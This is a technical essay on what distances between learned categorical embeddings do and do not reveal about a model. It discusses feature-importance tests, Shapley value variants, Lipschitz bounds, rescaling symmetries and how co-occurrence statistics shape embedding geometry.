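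The map-like plot of the state embeddings therefore doesn't show how much the network relies on the state and how much on the shop. It suggests that the state input had some effect during training, because embeddings with no effect on the output get no gradient and stay where they started. Another reason to expect some reliance on the state is that each state has about 93 shops on average, so its embedding gets far more updates than a single shop's, and training might well store regional effects there.

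Guo and Berkhahn report no test that would settle this, such as removing or shuffling the state or the shop. They averaged the predictions of five networks because individual networks varied noticeably, and the five could have differed in how much they relied on the shop and how much on the state.

Retraining without the state would test whether a network needs that input to predict well, not whether the original network relies on it. The shop's number carries the same information, so accuracy might hardly fall even if the original network relied heavily on the state. To test reliance, one would keep the trained network, change only the state of a shop in Bayern to Sachsen, and measure how much the predicted sales change.

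### Rows that could not exist

Many statisticians object to tests that use rows with combinations absent from the data, such as a Bayern shop with the state Sachsen. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, consider a model with sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the further examples of retired children and people who left school before they were born.

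Hooker and Mentch tested the effect in a simulation with ten features and a known linear formula for the outcome. Five of the features had a weight of 1. When two of these five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked the features in the right order.

In a smaller simulation, the outcome depended only on x1, but x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. A random forest's predictions followed x1 closely where there was data. In the empty corners, where one value is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x2. Shuffling moves many rows into those corners, so x2 appears to matter.

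The usual reply is that the model still has a definite output for unrealistic inputs. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values someone enters into the algorithm. An analyst who changes an entry intervenes on the software, so they can enter "male" and "pregnant" together without needing a person who matches. On this view, the forest's score for x2 is correct because the forest does respond to x2 in the corners. Hooker and Mentch show that permutation importance can misrepresent the formula that produced the data, which is different from misrepresenting the model.

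This reply works for the definition of reliance, but some responses are still more interesting than others. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such explanations depend on the model's behaviour outside the data, which may never matter in practice. They restrict the interventional method to realistic inputs. Similarly, an analyst of the loan model could swap occupations only among applicants with the same region and income band. Borgonovo and colleagues also propose three restricted shuffles, but two use a value's position in the distribution and the third uses small steps along a scale. None of the three applies directly to occupations, because occupations have no order.

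Restricted shuffles cannot help when one feature completely determines another. Every record from a given shop has the same state, so shuffling states within the shop leaves the column unchanged and gives an importance of zero, regardless of how the network works. Only an impossible row, which pairs a shop with the wrong state, can show whether the network uses the state. This could matter in practice, since a clerk might enter the wrong state, or the chain might reuse a shop's number for a new branch in another state.

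### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible rows, but they give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore. They want attribution methods to satisfy the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature with no effect on the output get zero credit.

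*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes the opposite side, with experiments against methods that evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises both sides and notes that attributions can depend on which redundant features the analyst chooses to count.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on US health survey data, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional form gave BMI no credit, while the conditional form gave it some and gave the other features less. Chen and colleagues think the conditional form could help to detect bias, since a model might use correlated features to recover a sensitive one that its makers had left out. But credit for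 BMI doesn't by itself show that the model is doing this, because the credit comes from correlations in the data.

Their first case study is about being true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster. This was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The result illustrates well what the interventional form measures, but it is weak independent evidence for that form.

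The second case study, about being true to the data, used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso dropped.

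They got similar results by keeping the interventional form and replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model can work as well as changing the explanation.

The interventional form is better for determining what a trained model relies on. The conditional form gives f = x1 and f = x2 the same values, and it would generally give the Rossmann state input credit even if the network ignored it. More generally, *MinShap* (2026) states that a feature may get a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known, because it is informative when some of them are missing.

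Researchers still disagree about which form should be standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional form, and repeats the objection about unrealistic inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard and omits the interventional form. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and want papers to state which form they used. If a paper doesn't, a reader who sees a large Shapley value for occupation can't tell whether the model uses occupation at all.

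### Reliance on one distinction

A model can rely on a feature without relying on every distinction among its values. Suppose that, with region and income fixed, the loan model gives nurses, teachers and electricians a score of 0.8 and waiters 0.4. It relies on occupation, but replacing "nurse" with "teacher" changes nothing. Guo and Berkhahn define a distance that measures this for any two values p and q:

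d(p, q) = average of |f(p, rest) − f(q, rest)|,

where "rest" stands for the other inputs. This is the output-difference distance. It is 0 for nurse and teacher and 0.4 for nurse and waiter.

The average effect of a feature can be small even when one rare value has a large effect. Suppose being a waiter halves an applicant's score, but only 1% of applicants are waiters. Randomly shuffling occupations moves only about 2% of applicants into or out of that occupation, so the average change in score is about 0.008.

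If nurse and teacher are close together on the map because the model treats them alike, the model does not rely on the difference between them. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from their closeness that the model relies on occupation. Evidence for that would have to come from other pairs, such as nurse and waiter.

Neither kind of reliance shows whether a feature affects the real outcome. Changing "waiter" to "nurse" on a form raises the score but doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. A feature can also affect the real outcome without the model relying on it. In the leukaemia simulation, a gene could help determine the drug response but have no effect on the Lasso's output, because the model had kept a correlated gene instead.

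## What a distance between two embeddings implies about the output

The distance between two embeddings limits how differently a model can treat the two values, but the limit depends on how sensitive the later layers are. Write e(a) for the embedding of value a, and f(a, z) for the model's output when the feature has value a and the other inputs are z. Suppose the later layers change their output by at most L for every unit that an embedding moves. Then

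|f(a, z) − f(b, z)| ≤ L × ‖e(a) − e(b)‖.

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the later layers. If "nurse" and "teacher" have identical embeddings, the right-hand side is zero, so swapping one for the other cannot change anyone's score. If all occupations share one embedding, the model cannot rely on occupation unless occupation also enters by another route. Conversely, if replacing "nurse" with "waiter" lowers an applicant's score by 0.4, the two embeddings must be at least 0.4/L apart.

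The bound applies to the vectors that the later layers receive. It doesn't apply to distances in a t-SNE plot or between averages, such as TabTransformer's markers for "student" and "single", because the model never computes with those. The bound also limits only the difference in scores, so two applicants whose scores differ by 0.01 can still get different decisions if the lender approves everyone above 0.5.

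### Closeness depends on the later layers

Nurse and teacher are 0.28 apart in the loan model's table. With L = 0.1, their scores can differ by at most 0.028, which is a useful guarantee. With L = 10, the limit is 2.8, which is no constraint on scores that run from 0 to 1. An analyst who knows only the distance can't tell which case applies.

L is hard to find for a real network. For a single linear layer, it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch any vector. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the simplest upper bound for a deeper network, which is the product of the layers' constants. This bound can grow quickly with depth. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3 give a bound of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

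A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate but had upper bounds on their sensitivity (Lipschitz constant) of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Among their language models with 145 million parameters, one with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, but matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true sensitivity of that model is probably far lower, since its largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. But exact Lipschitz constants take a great deal of computation to find, so an analyst usually has only a loose bound.

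*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that self-attention, the operation that mixes information between a transformer's inputs, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless those inputs stay within a bounded region. The vectors in an embedding table are bounded because the table has finitely many rows, but L can still be large.

An analyst could instead find a lower bound on L by swapping occupations on real applications and dividing each change in score by the distance between the two embeddings. The largest ratio is that bound. But this measures the changes in score directly, so the analyst no longer needs the distances to predict them.

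### Far apart with the same output

Even when L is known, a large distance doesn't imply a large difference in output. Take a model whose output is 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second:

| Two embeddings | Distance | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model's output for an embedding (x, y) is 0.8x − 0.6y. The outputs for two embeddings then differ by at most L times the distance between them, where L is exactly 1. The output for (3, 4) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, the same as for (0, 0), although the two are 5 apart. The output for (0.8, −0.6) is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, although it is only 1 away from (0, 0). Both pairs obey the bound, but a map of the embeddings would show (0, 0) much closer to the embedding with a different output than to the one with the same output.

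Moving an embedding along the direction (3, 4) never changes the output, which makes it a null direction. With one linear output and embeddings of d numbers, the null directions fill d − 1 dimensions. Larger networks needn't have exact null directions. The Rossmann network, for example, passes ten numbers for each shop to a first layer of 1,000 units, which probably respond at least slightly to every direction. But a direction with almost no effect would cause much the same problem.

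*Multiple Yield Curve Modeling and Forecasting using Deep Learning* states that closely related values have small distances between their embeddings and that very different values have larger ones. If L is moderate, the second claim follows from the bound, because a large difference in output requires some distance between embeddings. The first claim doesn't follow, because a model can treat two values identically even when their embeddings are far apart.

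### Measured distances between shops

Guo and Berkhahn checked how well embedding distances agree with the output-difference distance, d(p, q), for the shops in their sales model. The output-difference distance is the same in both directions, and d(p, r) is never more than d(p, q) + d(q, r). It differs from an ordinary distance only in that two different shops have a distance of zero if the model always gives the same output for both. Guo and Berkhahn suggest merging such values into one.

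Guo and Berkhahn drew 10,000 random pairs of shops and plotted the embedding distance of each pair against the distance between their outputs. The relation was roughly linear, with clear upper and lower boundaries. They ask why the boundaries exist but leave the question open. The Lipschitz bound explains one of them, because the average change in output can't exceed L times the embedding distance. The other boundary is more informative because the bound doesn't require it. It shows that shops with distant embeddings did get different predictions, so the shop embeddings had no strong null direction among the sampled pairs.

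This is good evidence that the shop distances track the model's behaviour. But the result might not hold for features with rarer values or weaker effects, because the average shop has about 900 records and a large effect on sales.

The match wasn't exact, and Guo and Berkhahn argue that it couldn't have been. They built a matrix with entries exp(−λ × d(p, q)) and found that it failed a condition (positive definiteness) that distances between points in ordinary space must meet. This result is doubtful because any distance that averages absolute differences over the same set of cases meets the condition. The failure probably came from sampling or rounding.

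Their conclusion can still be right, as a small example shows. Suppose there are only two kinds of applicant, and the model gives them these scores:

| Occupation | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The output-difference distance between A and D is 1, and B and C are each 0.5 from both. In ordinary space, the only point 0.5 from both A and D is the midpoint between them, so B and C would have to be the same point, but the distance between them is 1. Therefore, no embeddings of any length can reproduce these four occupations' output differences as straight-line distances.

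### Same outputs, different neighbours

Two models can give identical outputs on every possible input and still have different embedding maps. Take three values, p, q and r, and a model that multiplies each coordinate by 0.5 and adds the results. Now stretch the first coordinate tenfold and shrink its weight tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05:

| Value | Embedding | Output | Stretched embedding | Output |
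|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| q | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (10, 0) | 0.5 |
| r | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) | 1 |

Before the change, p's nearest neighbour is q, at a distance of 1. Afterwards it is r, at a distance of 2, because q is now at a distance of 10. The first map orders p's neighbours by how close their outputs are to p's, and the second reverses that order, but an analyst who saw only one map couldn't tell whether its order matched the outputs.

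Cosine similarity is just as easy to change. In the loan table, nurse is at (0.6, 0.8) and waiter is at (−0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.28. Stretching the second coordinate tenfold raises the cosine to 0.99, and stretching the first instead lowers it to −0.97. In either case, dividing the next layer's weights on the stretched coordinate by ten leaves every applicant's score unchanged.

The same change is possible in any network that first passes its embeddings through a linear layer, however complicated the rest is. If W is that layer's weight matrix and M is any invertible matrix, replace every embedding e with Me, and W with WM⁻¹. The layer's result is

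WM⁻¹ × Me = We,

so nothing after it changes. Very little of the map is safe from such changes. Identical embeddings stay identical, and a value exactly halfway between two others stays halfway, but distances and angles can change.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied this to the internal vectors of trained image classifiers. In a small network that recognises digits, a transformation of this kind left every prediction the same but changed the cosine similarity between pairs of images by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list). Cain takes this to mean that about 28% of neighbours changed, but an overlap of 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so closer to 16% changed. In a second network, which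 classifies photographs, a transformation that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of images.

Cain chose the transformations, so these numbers show what is possible for a fixed function, not what training produces. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a model that generates gene-activity data from a few hidden coordinates. Each run found similar clusters of cells, but the distances between clusters varied considerably from run to run. They propose measuring the distance between two points as the length of the path between them after the model has converted it to outputs. They prove that this distance is the same in equivalent models, under conditions that many modern generative models meet. Rescaling the embeddings also cannot affect Guo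 and Berkhahn's output-difference distance, because it depends only on outputs.

Strongly stretched directions are also common in practice. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 text embedding models and found that nine had much of their variance in a few directions. The choice of measure mattered more for those nine. The best alternative to cosine matched the reference similarity labels better than cosine did by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation, compared with 0.001 for the other ten.

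### Recommendations and arbitrary similarity

The best-known demonstration of this problem concerns recommender systems, where each film or product is one value of a categorical feature. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied linear models of a table X that records which users chose which items. The model's two matrices, A and B, are fitted to make XABᵀ as close as possible to X. Each row of B is an item's embedding, and each row of XA is a user's. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings (the sum of the products of matching coordinates).

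Training also includes a penalty on large numbers, of strength λ. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions, in which ‖·‖² stands for the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

In the first objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Let D be a diagonal matrix, which stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because D and D⁻¹ cancel. The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but the cosine similarities between items change. The objective therefore does not determine a unique cosine similarity between two items.

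Steck and colleagues show that when the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D makes the rows of B all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Every item then has a cosine of 0 with every other item, even if the same users always choose both. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result". Other choices of D give the same predictions but different similarities. With two items, for example, the rows could be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), whose cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (2.12, 0.71) and (2.12, −0.71), whose cosine is 0.8.

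They then simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Users had preferences among the clusters, and some items were more popular than others. They trained embeddings with 50 coordinates and plotted the cosine between every pair of items. Three reasonable choices of D for the first objective gave very different plots, some of which showed the true clusters much less clearly. This evidence is visual, since they didn't score how well each version recovered the clusters. But the argument doesn't depend on the simulation, because the algebra already proves the similarities are arbitrary.

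The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, so stretching one coordinate would change the total penalty. Its solution is unique up to rotation, which changes neither distances nor cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these similarities are the most useful ones. They also cite earlier experiments in which the first objective predicted new data better. A developer can therefore have a good reason to choose the first objective, even though its geometry is arbitrary.

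*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective rather than the measure. If every item embedding must have length 1 during training and the items are varied enough, stretching a coordinate would break this rule for some items, so D can no longer be chosen freely. Normalising the embeddings after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions.

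This works well for systems that score items by the dot product of normalised vectors, but it doesn't remove null directions in a network that passes the vectors to further layers. With the earlier weights (0.8, −0.6), the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) both have length 1 and point in opposite directions, but both give an output of 0.

### How much freedom a function leaves

Steck and colleagues considered one kind of rescaling. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network, which computes

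output = W₂W₁x.

Braun and colleagues' results apply directly to embedding tables. If x is a one-hot code, each column of W₁ is the embedding of one value, and W₂ is the read-out. They prove that a network can compute the same input-output function with almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors W₁x. For a task in which the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. Conversely, changing W₂ alone gives a different function with exactly the same hidden vectors.

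They then looked for conditions that would tie the geometry to the task. Good performance on new data isn't enough, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. Nor is robustness to noise in the inputs, for the same reason. Robustness to noise in the weights is enough. Random errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden vectors are long, and random errors in W₁ do more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of

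‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X now holds the training inputs. The networks that minimise this sum all have the same distances and angles between hidden vectors, and the training data determines what these are. In the hierarchy task, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar hidden vectors.

Nonlinear networks have much of the same freedom to change their embeddings without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label for every training image stayed the same, though the exact outputs could change. They also made changes that preserved the outputs exactly but removed the visible structure from the similarities between hidden vectors. Before these changes, images of the same digit had similar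 hidden vectors. Training from small random weights had produced this pattern, but the network could classify the images without it.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They identify three ways to change the hidden vectors without changing the function the network computes: adding, duplicating and rescaling features. For example, adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero changes the distances between hidden vectors but not the output.

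More hidden units allow more of these changes. Theiss and colleagues prove this result for a common family of networks that includes those with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. If no input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), a wide enough network can keep its function while its hidden similarities correlate almost perfectly with any chosen pattern or with its opposite. The one-hot codes of a single feature meet this condition, so a close match between a wide network's hidden similarities and a standard classification of occupations would not, by itself, be evidence about the function.

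### What weight decay can rescue

One objection to these constructions is that training rarely produces embeddings like them. Many training procedures include weight decay, which favours small weights by adding the sum of their squares to the loss. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) explains that if the product of two factors is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when the factors are equal in size. Stretching one coordinate tenfold and shrinking its weight tenfold usually makes the sum of squared weights much larger, so weight decay discourages it.

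In the example with p, q and r, the squares of the original embeddings and weights sum to 5.5, and those of the stretched version sum to about 104. The smallest possible sum for the same three outputs is about 2.24, with the embeddings on a single line at 0, 0.47 and 0.95 and a weight of 1.06. The outputs are still 0, 0.5 and 1, but the distances between embeddings are now exactly proportional to the differences in output. So for a model with one linear output, minimizing the weight decay penalty while keeping the outputs the same removes both the null directions and the freedom to rescale.

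With several outputs, distances between embeddings are no longer proportional to differences in output. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026) gives the minimum for two matrices with a fixed product. It is unique up to rotation, so the distances are unique. Each direction's spread in the embeddings is the square root of its spread in the scores. If one pattern of differences is 100 times as large as another in the scores, it is only 10 times as large in the embeddings. The order of a value's neighbours can therefore differ between the embeddings and the outputs.

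Theiss and colleagues give the strongest version of the reply for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, the smallest weights give a single geometry, whatever the network's width. In this geometry, features with no effect on the output disappear and the others count in proportion to their contribution to the function, so the geometry reflects what the network computes.

An analyst would need to know that training had reached this minimum, and it often doesn't. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* notes that existing theory doesn't prove that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, gets there. Random noise in training can also move the weights elsewhere. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small linear networks to copy their input, using training targets that contained random errors. All the optimal networks computed the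 same function, but training consistently favoured particular ones. In a two-layer network, the first layer stretched each direction by the fourth root of the variance of its errors, so a direction with 16 times the variance was stretched twice as much.

Weight decay reduced these differences, but the theory predicts that no finite amount removes them completely. Writing each weight matrix as a product of two matrices allows the same functions but gave a different result, with no uneven stretching. The geometry therefore partly reflected the noise in the targets and how the programmer had written the layers. Arditi and colleagues studied only simple models with a constant learning rate, so the size of the effect in a loan or sales model is unknown.

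Weight decay also changes what the model computes. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that when a layer is a product of two matrices, penalising their squared entries also penalises the total stretch of the product, which pushes it towards fewer active directions. Retraining a loan model with stronger weight decay to get a more meaningful map could therefore produce a map of a model that gives different scores.

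Cain proposes whitening as an alternative to minimising the weights for choosing a unique geometry. Whitening rescales the embeddings to have equal spread in every direction, as Park and colleagues did with Gemma's token vectors. It enlarges a direction that the model barely uses until its spread matches that of the directions that matter most, whereas minimising the weights shrinks that direction. Both methods can be applied without changing any output, yet they can give the same occupation different nearest neighbours.

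## Why embedding distances follow correlations in the data

A model could compute the same function with many different arrangements of its embeddings, but the arrangements in real models are rarely arbitrary. Training moves each embedding in many small steps, and statistics of the training records determine the direction and size of those steps. Some of these statistics involve the target, while others involve only which values appear together or how often a value appears.

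### Values that need the same corrections

Take a simple loan model that adds up a contribution from each input and converts the total to a probability of repayment, p. An occupation with embedding e contributes u · e, where u is a list of weights. Write y = 1 for an applicant who repaid and y = 0 for one who didn't. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the gradient for one application is (p − y) × u. Averaged over all records, one training step therefore moves the embedding of occupation a by

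η × r(a) × (repayment rate of a − average prediction for a) × u,

where r(a) is the share of applicants who have that occupation.

Suppose the untrained model gives every applicant a 0.5 probability of repaying. Nurses repay 90% of the time, teachers 88% and waiters 60%, and each group makes up 10% of applicants. The first training step moves the nurse embedding by 0.040, the teacher embedding by 0.038 and the waiter embedding by 0.010, each multiplied by the common factor η × u. The nurse and teacher embeddings move by similar amounts because the model underestimates the two groups' repayment rates by similar amounts.

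Embedding distances also depend on how often each category appears in the data. If pilots also repay 90% of the time but make up only 2.5% of applicants, their first step is 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.010, the same as the waiters'. Early in training, pilots may therefore be closer to waiters than to nurses. The difference between pilots and nurses fades only if training continues until the predictions for pilots match their repayment rate.

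*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) derives an equation of the same form for a network that sums the embeddings of a sequence of tokens and predicts a label. At first, each embedding moves at a speed proportional to the token's frequency, in a direction that depends on how often each label accompanies the token. The result assumes very small starting weights. This assumption matters in the loan example because, if u stays fixed, every step is along u, so any starting difference at right angles to u remains. With large random starting values, nurse and teacher could end up with the same effect on the score even though their embeddings are far apart.

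A follow-up, *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026), trained small networks on arithmetic with pairs of numbers, giving each number its own embedding. In the multiplication task, the embeddings soon formed clusters such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 3, 6, 12, which grouped numbers with similar distributions of answers. In a modular addition task, where the answer is a remainder, every number occurs with every answer equally often. The embeddings first pointed in nearly the same direction, while the network could not yet do the task. They later spread into a ring, as training began to reflect which answers go with which pairs of numbers.

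The early map in the modular task accurately recorded the answer frequencies, which were useless for the task. The loan model can have a similar problem. At the start of training, corrections depend on raw repayment rates, so the embeddings for nurses and teachers can move together just because both groups live in a prosperous region. Once the model has learned the effect of region, its predictions account for it, and the remaining corrections reflect differences that region doesn't explain. The meaning of closeness can therefore depend on when training stopped.

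The general idea appeared earlier in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), which solved the training equations of a linear network that predicts the properties of items. The paper showed how the network learns to distinguish the items step by step when their properties form a hierarchy.

### Values that always appear together

Values of different features can become close for a reason that doesn't involve the target. Suppose the loan model places all values in one shared space and adds their embeddings:

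h = e(occupation) + e(region) + e(income band).

The later layers receive only the sum h. Suppose also that every miner in the records lives in a region called Valley, and everyone in Valley is a miner. Let m be the embedding of "miner" and v that of "Valley".

On a miner's application, h contains m and v, each added once. A small change to m therefore has the same effect on the loss as the same change to v, so their gradients are equal. On every other application, both gradients are zero. The gradient formula that Yao and colleagues derive in *Context Staircase* has the same property, because it depends on a token's identity only through how many times the token occurs in each input.

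If G is the shared gradient, one step of plain gradient descent gives

(m − ηG) − (v − ηG) = m − v.

Training never changes the difference between the two embeddings. Suppose m starts at (0.3, −0.1) and v at (−0.2, 0.4), and training adds (2, 1) to both. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.71 before and after. But their cosine similarity rises from −0.71 to 0.96, because the shared movement is much longer than the original difference. An analyst who uses cosine similarity would therefore conclude that training had brought the two together.

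Weight decay of strength λ shrinks every embedding slightly at each step, so the difference becomes

(1 − ηλ)(m − v).

With ηλ = 0.0001, less than 1% of the original difference between the two embeddings remains after 50,000 steps, and the difference approaches zero as training continues. The result also holds for AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales each update according to past gradients, because the two embeddings have the same past gradients.

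This derivation doesn't use repayment. Weight decay draws both embeddings to the origin if being a miner has no effect on the score, and they coincide at some other point if it has a large effect. The distance between them is zero in both cases, so it is evidence that the values appear together but not of how much the model relies on either. The Lipschitz bound doesn't help here, because it limits how much the output changes when one value replaces another in the same column, and "Valley" can't be an occupation.

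Most real pairs overlap only partly. When training with weight decay has settled, the average gradient on each embedding exactly balances the decay, so

m = −(1/λ) × average gradient on m,

and likewise for v. In the difference m − v, the rows that contain both values cancel out. Only rows that contain one without the other can keep the embeddings apart. Even a strong association may leave many such rows. Nearly all students in a bank's records may be single, but most single customers aren't students.

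The derivation also assumes that the network sums its embeddings. A network that concatenates them, as the Rossmann model does, applies separate weights to each feature, so the gradients on "miner" and "Valley" differ and their embeddings need not become close. Zhou and colleagues found that values that always appeared together in their artificial data were no closer than other values. Either separate weights or a lack of weight decay could explain that result.

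### Co-occurrence as the objective

Some methods train embeddings on co-occurrence alone. Word2vec, which popularised word embeddings, learns to predict which words appear near each other in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that such training approximately makes the dot product of two words' embeddings match

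M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ × (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))).

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would if they were independent. M is 0 when the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they occur together three times as often. This kind of model is designed so that the geometry of its embeddings is a compressed table of co-occurrence.

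De Meulemeester and De Moor, in *Unsupervised Embeddings for Categorical Variables*, applied word-embedding methods to tables by treating each row as a sentence. They let the context span the whole row because the order of columns has no meaning. Their toy dataset had columns for an animal, its activity and its disposition. They set the probability of "Dog" to 0.8 when the activity was "Barks", and the probability of "Playful" to 0.85 when the animal was "Dog". GloVe, a method that fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, placed these related values close together and separated the three columns. Two versions of word2vec separated the columns well but often failed to capture the relations between values.

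De Meulemeester and De Moor then used records of nursery-school applications whose final decisions came from a known hierarchy of rules. GloVe's plot grouped columns that the rules combine, such as the parents' employment and the child's current nursery, and they conclude that the method recovered most of the hierarchy. But their own measure of dependence was 0 for every pair of columns that excluded the decision, so the values in those pairs occurred together no more than chance would predict. The grouping probably came from the columns' relations to the decision, which was also embedded, or from how common their values were. An embedding method without a designated target can therefore still pick up a target that is in the table.

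A more recent example, *CardiCat* (2025), learns embeddings for categorical features by compressing and reconstructing whole rows. Its loss includes a term that stops the embeddings from collapsing together, which partly determines the distances between them.

### Circles for months and curves for years

Language models often arrange the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to a symmetry in the text. Relative to chance, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as May and June. The paper calls this translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence unchanged.

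A smaller example with four seasons shows how this produces a circle. Suppose M has these values:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right. The following embeddings have these dot products, apart from rounding:

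- **Winter:** (0.71, 0, 0.71)
- **Spring:** (0, 0.71, 0.71)
- **Summer:** (−0.71, 0, 0.71)
- **Autumn:** (0, −0.71, 0.71)

The third coordinate is the same for all four seasons, so subtracting the average removes it. The first two place the seasons at equal steps around a circle.

For twelve months, write C(d) for the value of M at an interval of d months. Multiplying the matrix M by a cosine wave with a period of one year gives the same wave times a constant:

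sum over j of C(j − m) × cos(2πj/12) = k × cos(2πm/12),

where k is the sum of C(d) × cos(2πd/12) over all intervals d. Such a wave is an eigenvector of M, and k is its eigenvalue. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Word2vec-style training keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue, so a month's coordinates are cosines and sines of its position in the year. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two principal components therefore form a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples.

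Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a language model. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about those years, which breaks the symmetry. The word "May" was out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the principal components. Both exceptions are to be expected if the geometry follows the text.

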